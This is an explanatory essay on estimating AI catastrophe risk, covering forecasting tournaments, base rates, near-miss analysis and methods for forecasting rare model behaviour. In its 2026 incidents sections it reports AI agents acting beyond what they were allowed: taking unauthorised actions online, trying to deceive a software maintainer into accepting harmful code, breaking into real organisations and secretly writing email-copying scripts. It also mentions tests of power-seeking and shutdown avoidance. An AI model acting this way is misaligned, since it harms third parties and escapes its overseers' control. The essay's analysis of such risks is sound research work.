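Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Another had never seen people change their minds in a written comment thread and wished there had been calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. According to another comment, 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out.

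### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. It recruited eleven experts who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

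This time participants had video calls and eight weeks to focus on one subject. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

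Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor engagement was probably not why they still disagreed. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said he had seen no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

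Karger's account of the sceptics shows why the effect is so small. They gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower it only to about 0.09% if METR finds nothing, because

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%

A positive finding would therefore make the less worried group's estimate ten times as high, though that group thinks such a finding is very unlikely. The increase would close less than one percentage point of a gap of more than twenty. The change looks much larger as a ratio. If the more worried group stayed at 25%, its estimate would go from 250 times the other group's to 25 times.

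A crux can narrow the gap between two sides on average only if they also disagree about how likely each answer is. A consistent person's present probability is the average of the probabilities she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks that answer is. If both sides agree on how likely each answer is, and the same side stays more worried whatever the answer, the average gap afterwards equals the gap today.

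The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

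Much of the disagreement over 2100 therefore seems to be about speed. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Neither starting point is a forecast that anyone can score by 2030. The sceptics' figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, and many of them considered it worryingly high. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance.

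Both groups also said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because they would assume their peers had learned something important. That is sensible when each peer has thought independently, but if they are all waiting for one another, the group may keep its view for no good reason.

Newcomers to the subject change their estimates more readily. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, followed by a conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The median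 answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

Ten experts are too few to show a trend, and people who go to such a talk are not typical. Their mean estimate beforehand was already 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The Harvard survey still shows that about an hour of argument can change the minds of people without settled views, although a good talk by a sceptic might have moved them the other way.

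*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the arguments may have made the others more concerned, or concerned people may have been more likely to read them. In the Harvard audience, familiarity was not significantly related to estimates made before the talk.

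### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most dramatic evidence that these estimates depend on how the question is asked came from the institute's surveys of college graduates. Their median probability of extinction by AI fell from 2%, which is between the XPT medians for superforecasters and experts, to 1 in 30 million when they were shown ten example probabilities and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The examples included death by lightning, a coin landing tails (1 in 2) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

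The institute changed the form of the answer and the examples at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. People usually see odds like "1 in a million" for lotteries and percentages for elections, so the form alone might suggest a very different sort of number. Or the examples might account for most of the difference, since 1 in 30 million is quite close to the figure for a newborn becoming president.

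An experiment with four groups could separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of seeing examples. Two groups would see no examples, with one answering in percentages and the other as "1 in X". The other two would first see examples in the same form as their answers, so the lightning example would appear as 0.0003% in one group and 1 in 300,000 in the other. The institute's surveys cover only two of these four combinations. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement suggested a similar test that would also try examples of more common events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

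The institute did not repeat the comparison with the XPT's superforecasters and experts. An employee, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect in these groups, because most of the experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If the "1 in X" format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only a thousand, it would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

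The percentage scale doesn't seem to have prevented superforecasters from giving tiny answers. They answered in percentages, and their median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. If the risk were the same every year, that would imply about 0.001% by 2100, but they gave nearly 400 times as much. They may expect most of the danger to come later, with more capable systems. Or they may have thought of 2030 as the near future, when extreme events are very unlikely, and of 2100 as unknown.

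Definitions affected the superforecasters' answers too. They gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance of existing by 2060. A survey at the end of the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something that transformed the world as deeply. The superforecasters gave AGI in this sense only a 13% chance by 2070.

Newer research suggests that even a neutral-looking question can shift people's answers. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, proposes that people report a mixture of what they believe and a default that the question suggests. If θ is the belief, d the default and α the weight on the default, the reported probability is

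(1 − α)θ + αd

The default treats all the options as equally likely, so it is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% when there are four options. Zihlmann tested this in groups of four people, where the average chance of ranking first was 25%. People who estimated only whether they would rank first or not gave an average of 38%, while those who divided 100% among all four ranks gave first place 22%. He found the same kind of effect in guesses about urns, sports bets and forecasts of inflation, even when the payments rewarded truthful answers.

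Comparing the average answers to two such versions of a question gives α, the weight on the default. In the ranking experiment, changing the default by 25 percentage points changed the average answer by 16 points, so α is about 16/25, or 0.64. Removing the default's contribution from either average leaves a belief of about 17%. On this model, people who had looked overconfident on the yes-or-no question were underconfident.

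When the probability is tiny, a much weaker pull towards the default answer would be enough to hide what people believe. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction by AI is 1 in 30 million, but gives a 4% weight to the default of 50% on a yes-or-no question, will report about 2% (0.04 × 50%), which is the graduates' median. With a weight below 1%, she would report the superforecasters' 0.38%.

This doesn't show that anyone's real belief is that low. The mixture model is simple, none of Zihlmann's four tests involved probabilities near one in a million, and his results concern averages rather than medians. The "1 in X" question may also have had its own default, somewhere among the examples.

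His method would also be hard to use for extinction. Researchers could ask one group whether AI will cause extinction, ask another to divide 100% among five possible futures, and estimate α from the difference. But a small error in α would greatly change the implied belief. If people report 2% on the yes-or-no question, an α of 4% implies that they believe the probability is practically zero, while an α of 3% implies that they believe it is about 0.5%. So the method could show that the pull exists without revealing whether people believe the probability is 1 in 200 or 1 in 30 million.

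A related problem is that fixed answer bands can hide how small a probability is. The lowest option in the Harvard survey was "under 5%", which Kestin and Soares counted as 2.5% when they calculated averages. Someone who put the probability at 1 in 30 million would therefore have been counted as saying 2.5%.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. In 2022, he and his co-authors had proposed training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise with probabilities below 1% and see the results. In September 2025, the institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

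### The questions that have been settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's shorter-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

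| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result of July 2025 looks especially bad for the superforecasters, but taken alone it proves little. Good forecasters should see about one in 43 of their 2.3% events happen. If a forecaster answers 38 unrelated questions, and each has one surprising outcome with a true probability of 2.3%, the chance that at least one surprise happens is

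1 − 0.977³⁸ ≈ 59%

Anyone who searches a long list of forecasts for the worst miss will usually find one like this. The experts gave the gold medal a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' figure, so the result is only modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better.

The four results together are more informative. If they were independent, their joint probability would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts', which would favour the experts' forecasts by a ratio of about 65. That ratio is too high, because all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If the four had been certain to happen or fail together, they would count as only one result. The right ratio is probably somewhere between 3.7 and 65.

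Still, several errors in the same direction are hard to explain by an oddity of one test. They suggest that the superforecasters wrongly expected AI in general to improve slowly, which would also affect their forecasts for 2050 and 2100. The experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts were more wrong than superforecasters about some climate technology. They expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000.

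Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

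The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will have a perfect record until the first catastrophe, so that record is no reason to trust the rule about extinction. But the record does show that scoring well on such questions takes less insight than one might think.

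The institute had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about any of the long-term risks. More and less accurate participants gave similar answers about 2100.

This may be because short-run forecasting skill is unrelated to skill at judging extinction risk, but 38 questions are also a noisy test of skill. If only a tenth of the variation in people's scores came from lasting differences in ability, a true correlation of 0.4 between ability and beliefs about risk would show up as about 0.13. A sample of 169 people would often miss a correlation that small. For now, neither the superforecasters nor the experts can cite their forecasting record as evidence for their view of extinction risk.

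More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and AI experts, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. If he has, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

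The XPT's forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute now collects newer ones through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it describes in *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Over three years, the panel regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy experts, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts tended to expect faster progress.

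By the eighth round, superforecasters no longer gave later dates than experts on at least one important question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median chance of this before 2100 was 80%. Assuming that it happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

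The XPT's superforecasters gave only about a 20% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, compared with about 45% among its experts. The two tournaments used different definitions and different people, so the figures don't show exactly how far opinion has moved. But if superforecasters now expect AGI about as early as experts do, any remaining gap between their estimates of extinction by 2100 would have to come mostly from what they expect AGI to do. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't update the XPT's extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%, which still describe what people thought in 2022.

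Panellists may also be repeating the XPT's main error about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers the fourth round, comments that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, several years of surprises have not corrected the bias.

One of the panel's questions asked people to predict how others would judge AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as though they were direct probabilities of the outcomes, and corrected its report after readers pointed out the error. Such a prediction can differ widely from the forecaster's own probability, because a person who expects 30% of a panel to choose some description of the future may herself think that future almost certain or almost impossible.

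## What base rates can say about an event without precedent

The sceptics and the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration both reasoned from past cases, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Any event belongs to many reference classes, whose base rates can be very different. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

### Two base rates for the same 74 years

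In the 18th century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect when the probability of an event is completely unknown. He assumed that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens at least once in the next m trials is then

m / (n + m + 1)

AI has never caused a catastrophe in the 70 years since the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. If each year is a trial, the chance of at least one in the 74 years to 2100 is 74/145, or about 51%, by Laplace's rule of succession.

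Humanity's own record gives a much lower figure. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. They use it to limit the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes that nobody has discovered. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. The chance of natural extinction over 74 years is therefore at most

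1 − e^(−74/14,000) ≈ 0.5%

A less cautious limit is the annual risk that would have given humans a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long, which is 1 in 87,000. The rule of three gives a similar figure, 1 in 67,000. If we count the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared, the one-in-ten limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 0.01% in total by 2100.

The 51% comes mostly from Laplace's starting assumption, which makes the chance of a catastrophe in the very first year one half. In 1956 his rule would have given a 99% chance of catastrophe by 2026. Seventy years without one have lowered the estimate, but it uses no other fact about AI, so it would be 51% for anything else that AI has not yet done. The rule also gives inconsistent answers when the event is divided into kinds. Suppose there are three independent kinds of AI catastrophe, none of which has happened. Each gets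 51%, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.49³, or about 88%, although the rule gives 51% for AI catastrophe as a whole.

The result also depends on when the count begins.

| Record without a catastrophe | Years | Chance by 2100 under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Modern neural networks, since about 2012 | 14 | 83% |
| AI research, since 1956 | 70 | 51% |
| Industrial technology, since about 1760 | 266 | 22% |
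| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.04% |

One can defend each of these starting dates, and the highest answer is more than 2,000 times the lowest.

The 0.5% is supported by much better evidence, but that evidence concerns asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limit covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. That humans survived 200,000 years without AI doesn't show that AI is safe, and they mention AGI as a danger people should be cautious about dismissing.

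### Choosing the starting point with more care

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to repair Laplace's rule with what he called semi-informative priors. He wanted to estimate when AGI would arrive, using only very general facts about research. He replaced Laplace's initial one half with a first-trial probability f, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

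m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

When f is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. The chance of AGI by 2100 is 30% if f is 1/100, 17% (74/443) if f is 1/300, and 6% if f is 1/1,000.

Davidson chose values of f from several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a scientific field was trying to build, developments that transformed work and society, and mathematical conjectures that had yet to be proved. He also tried measuring trials by the growth in researchers or computing power, since a year of AI research in the 2020s involves far more effort than a year in the 1960s. His central estimate was about an 8% chance by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

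This is a clear improvement, because a reader can see which comparison produced each number and replace it. But Davidson deliberately left out how far AI has come, and by 2026 anyone estimating when AGI will arrive should give that evidence much more weight than the prior. His prior also covers only the arrival of AGI. To get the probability of catastrophe, we have to multiply by the chance that AGI causes one, which his reference classes don't cover. With a 17% chance of AGI, the probability of catastrophe is 1.7% if that second chance is one in ten and 0.017% if it is one in a thousand.

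We could look for a base rate for that factor too. If we count a hundred technologies that transformed society, none of which ended humanity, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of doing so. If we count a thousand, the chance is 1 in 1,002. Nobody can say how many there have been, since it is unclear whether the steam engine and the railway are one technology or two.

### Failed warnings and overconfident plans

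Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI catastrophe has no usable reference class, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* they quote Philip Tetlock's argument for seeking one anyway. In 2015 a Greek exit from the euro seemed unique, because no country had left before. Tetlock points out that a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. He thinks such comparisons are useful even for shocks like the collapse of the Soviet Union. They may give different base rates, but a forecaster who has looked at several is less likely to give too much weight to the details of one case.

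Kahneman gave a well-known example from his own work in the 1970s, when he and some colleagues were writing a school textbook on judgement. The group, which included an expert on curricula, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The group carried on anyway, and the book took eight years.

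Predictions of disaster often fail. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines that decade killed far fewer. A forecaster who remembers such cases will start with a low probability when she hears another detailed and frightening story, and ask what makes this one different.

It is hard to say how low she should start, because nobody has a complete list of warnings. People had warned for years about a pandemic before Covid-19, and about the levees in New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina broke them in 2005. Other predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. Computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000, after programmers had spent years correcting the date errors people had warned about. If we count only predictions of the end of the world, even a hundred failures would be weak evidence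 against a 1% chance for each.

### A new kind of agent

The strongest case against the usual reference classes comes from extinctions among the animals that live alongside humans. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* compares recent extinctions with the average rate over the last two million years. At that rate, about nine of the 29,400 vertebrate species it assessed would die out between 1900 and 2050. About 543 vertebrate species have already disappeared since 1900. If the species now on the brink also disappear by 2050, the total will reach 1,058, or 117 times the background rate. That total is hypothetical, but the 543 losses alone show that someone in 1900 who relied on two million years of fossils would have underestimated extinctions by a factor of at least 60.

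Humans were a new kind of agent, so the record from before they existed was a poor guide to what they would do. People who fear AI argue that human history would be just as poor a guide to systems more capable than humans. This is a good reason not to apply the natural extinction rate to AI.

But the argument doesn't avoid the reference class problem, because we still have to choose which animals to compare ourselves with. The 543 lost species are only about 2% of those assessed, so most vertebrate species have survived humans so far. But well over half of the large mammals of the Americas vanished after people arrived, although a changing climate may have contributed. Humans also have an advantage over these animals, because we design and test AI systems and have some means of switching them off, while the animals had no such control over us.

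The extinction risk from a new technology could exceed the limit for natural causes even if the technology is not an agent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Because both inputs are guesses, the calculation illustrates how easily a new danger could exceed the old base rate but doesn't establish that one has.

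### Records that only survivors can read

People can study their species' past only if the species has survived. If an asteroid had wiped out humanity 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to count it. This form of survivorship bias may make the past look safer than it was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how much observer selection could bias estimates of extinction risk that are based on a species' past survival. In their most extreme model, a species always needs the same length of time, say 200,000 years, to develop science. Every species that can study its own past will therefore have survived at least that long, however high the risk was, so only the years after science appeared would be evidence of safety.

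The bias is much weaker if science can appear early by luck. Suppose that extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science after a million. Most such species die out without studying their past. The few that do study it typically develop science within about 1,000 years, so they find a short record. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of low risk. In this model, survivorship bias raises the limits on the risk of natural extinction by less than a factor of two, even if science is extremely unlikely to appear.

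The researchers also tried models in which science requires many steps or becomes more likely over time. In these models, a high risk could go undetected, but only if the chance of science appearing within 10,000 years were less than one in a trillion. They consider that unrealistic. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but spread widely in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Since some groups were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, these developments can't have followed a fixed timetable.

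They also compared their limits with records that depend much less on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the median for human-like species is roughly 620,000 to 970,000 years, depending on the correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. These records are all consistent with a natural extinction risk well below 1 in 14,000 a year.

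Survivorship is a smaller problem for the 70 years of AI research. People could already do science in 1956, so even in the most extreme model all 70 years count as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie makes a similar point with the example of a man who survives a firing squad because every marksman missed. The man couldn't have noticed anything if they had hit him, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. The years without an AI catastrophe are still weak evidence, because for nearly all of that time no AI system could have caused one.

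### How nuclear engineers use near misses

Engineers can estimate the frequency of an accident that has rarely or never happened if its early stages happen often. A reactor core, for example, is damaged only if several things go wrong together. A pump may fail, then the backup pump, and then the operators may misread their instruments. Engineers draw these sequences as a tree with a probability at each branch. Many of the probabilities come from records of real pumps and valves.

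Since about 1980, US nuclear regulators have used such trees to analyse near misses. They take a real event, such as the loss of one pump, and calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage, given the safeguards that were still working. They call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. Adding up the chances and dividing by the years of operation gives a rough accident rate.

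Suppose that reactors run for a total of 1,000 years and have twenty near misses. In eighteen of them the chance of core damage was 1 in 10,000, and in the other two it was 1 in 100. The estimated rate is

(18 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00002

or about one accident in 46,000 reactor-years, although no accident has happened. The two worst events account for more than 90% of it, so the estimate depends far more on judging those two correctly than on counting the rest.

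Near misses can also show engineers what to repair. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve after about twenty minutes. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, at nearly full power. The operators there took more than two hours to find the open valve, and much of the core melted.

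### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI developers and testers began to report events that look like near misses. The most useful report for estimating a frequency comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. He refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

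Ten in 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 14%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the interval assumes that the runs were independent and they weren't. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unauthorised actions were part of a single line of activity.

The 8% also depends on which models the institute happened to test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had such cases in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined. The rate might have been about one in five if the institute had tested only Mythos 5, and about one in eighty if it had left that model out.

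AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial AI.

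Anthropic's own tests produced a rate nearly 2,000 times lower than the British one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, or 1 in 23,500, a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The company had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. To compare the two rates properly, we would need to know how many of the 141,006 runs had the same error, since a model in a sealed environment cannot attack anyone outside it.

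The incident rate fell again when Anthropic searched more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the larger search found one more incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed until August. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because its denominator is much larger and probably includes many runs in which nothing could have gone wrong, not because the models became safer.

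The cause of the incidents also matters. In July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If so, better configuration should prevent most of them. A later assessment by Anthropic also identified two recurring alignment problems. Its models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Those tendencies could appear in other settings, which makes the incidents more relevant to future systems, even though their frequency is uncertain.

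### Estimating rare behaviour from small samples

Tests usually involve hundreds or thousands of requests, while a popular model receives billions a day. A behaviour too rare to appear in testing may therefore appear often in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate in advance how often such behaviours will occur.

Their method relies on the fact that a model can give different answers to the same request. A request that the model refuses nearly every time may still produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers measured this chance for every request in a small sample and looked at how it rose among the riskiest requests. If Q(n) is the level that only one request in n exceeds, they assumed that for large n

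−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest requests. The form comes from extreme value theory, which Taleb recommends for record losses.

Suppose that the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The negative natural logarithm of the chance has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest request in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore predict harmful answers in wider use even if the test produced none.

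Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger samples. In their misuse tests, which covered requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their sample sizes, the share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

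They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off, varying its general instructions. Forecasts of how often the instructions would lead to such a choice were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does as an agent.

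Accuracy within a factor of ten is impressive for events that nobody has yet seen, and it would be very useful for deciding whether a model needs another safeguard. But the tests extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a million-fold extrapolation, and nobody has checked the method over that range.

The method also assumes that the requests in testing resemble those in use. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and users find new tasks for new models. An agent might also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested, and AISI still doesn't know when its agents believed their targets were real. Most importantly, researchers have to know which behaviour they are looking for and be able to recognise it in a single answer, and no single answer from a current model is a catastrophe.

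### From incidents to a catastrophe

To get from the frequency of incidents to the probability of a catastrophe, we need at least three more quantities. One is exposure, the number of occasions on which an AI system could go wrong. Another is severity, the chance that an unauthorised action would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it. The last is the chance that people fail to stop it. If these are N, s and h, and r is the frequency of unauthorised actions, then

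expected catastrophes per year = N × r × s × h

Suppose that agents complete a million runs a year under conditions like those of the British test, and that 8% of the runs go wrong. That makes 80,000 incidents, and the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 1% if about one incident in 8 million ended in catastrophe. At Anthropic's rate there would be about 43 incidents, and roughly one in 4,300 would have to end in catastrophe to give the same 1% chance. The incident counts can't show whether either figure is realistic, because they contain no information about incidents that ended in catastrophe.

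Exposure is the easiest of the three to measure, but published figures often leave it out. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project with UK government funding, recorded more than 300 reported incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). AI may have become harder to control that month, but people may also have used more agents, or reported more incidents because the Hugging Face attack was in the news. Telling these explanations apart would require some measure of how much people were using AI.

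Severity is much harder to estimate, because it requires extrapolating from small harms to enormous ones. titotal uses terrorism to show what can go wrong. Researchers have recorded more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, and with each tenfold increase in deaths, attacks become rarer by a steady factor. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years, a figure that titotal advises readers not to take seriously. The data cover three powers of ten in attack size, and the extrapolation covers seven more. The exponent that describes the pattern also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven powers of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

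There are far fewer deaths from AI to extrapolate from, and they would be evidence only about past systems. Extinction is also hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to reach people in almost every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. An agent's success in deceiving a software maintainer does not show that it could cause such a catastrophe.

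The incidents provide some mixed evidence about how people respond. A careful maintainer stopped the worst attempt in the British test, but AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed that its models had broken in. If the ten British runs had been independent, the absence of harm in all ten would only rule out a chance of harm above about 26% per run.

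We also cannot safely multiply average values of the three quantities, because more capable systems may be worse on all of them. Suppose that severity and the chance of a failed response are each 1 in 1,000 for 99 agents in 100, but both are one half for the hundredth. Multiplying the averages gives about 1 in 28,000. Multiplying the two values for each agent and then averaging gives the correct figure, 1 in 400, which is about 70 times higher. Nearly all the danger comes from the one unusual agent, and we could learn almost nothing about it from a record of ordinary agents.

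Better records would still help with the parts of the risk that people can measure. In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent exceeds its limits without being told to. An article in Eurasia Review argues that developers should also report near misses in a common format, covering the agent's task, the limit it crossed and how people contained it. Analysts could then compare incidents across companies, as nuclear regulators compare reactors.

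They would find it much harder to calculate how close each incident came to disaster. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Engineers know roughly how often a reactor's backup pump fails when the main pump has failed, but nobody knows how often an agent that writes such a script goes on to run it.

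## How errors in the argument limit very small and very large estimates

Engineers who know how often every pump fails can still leave a pump out of their diagram. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

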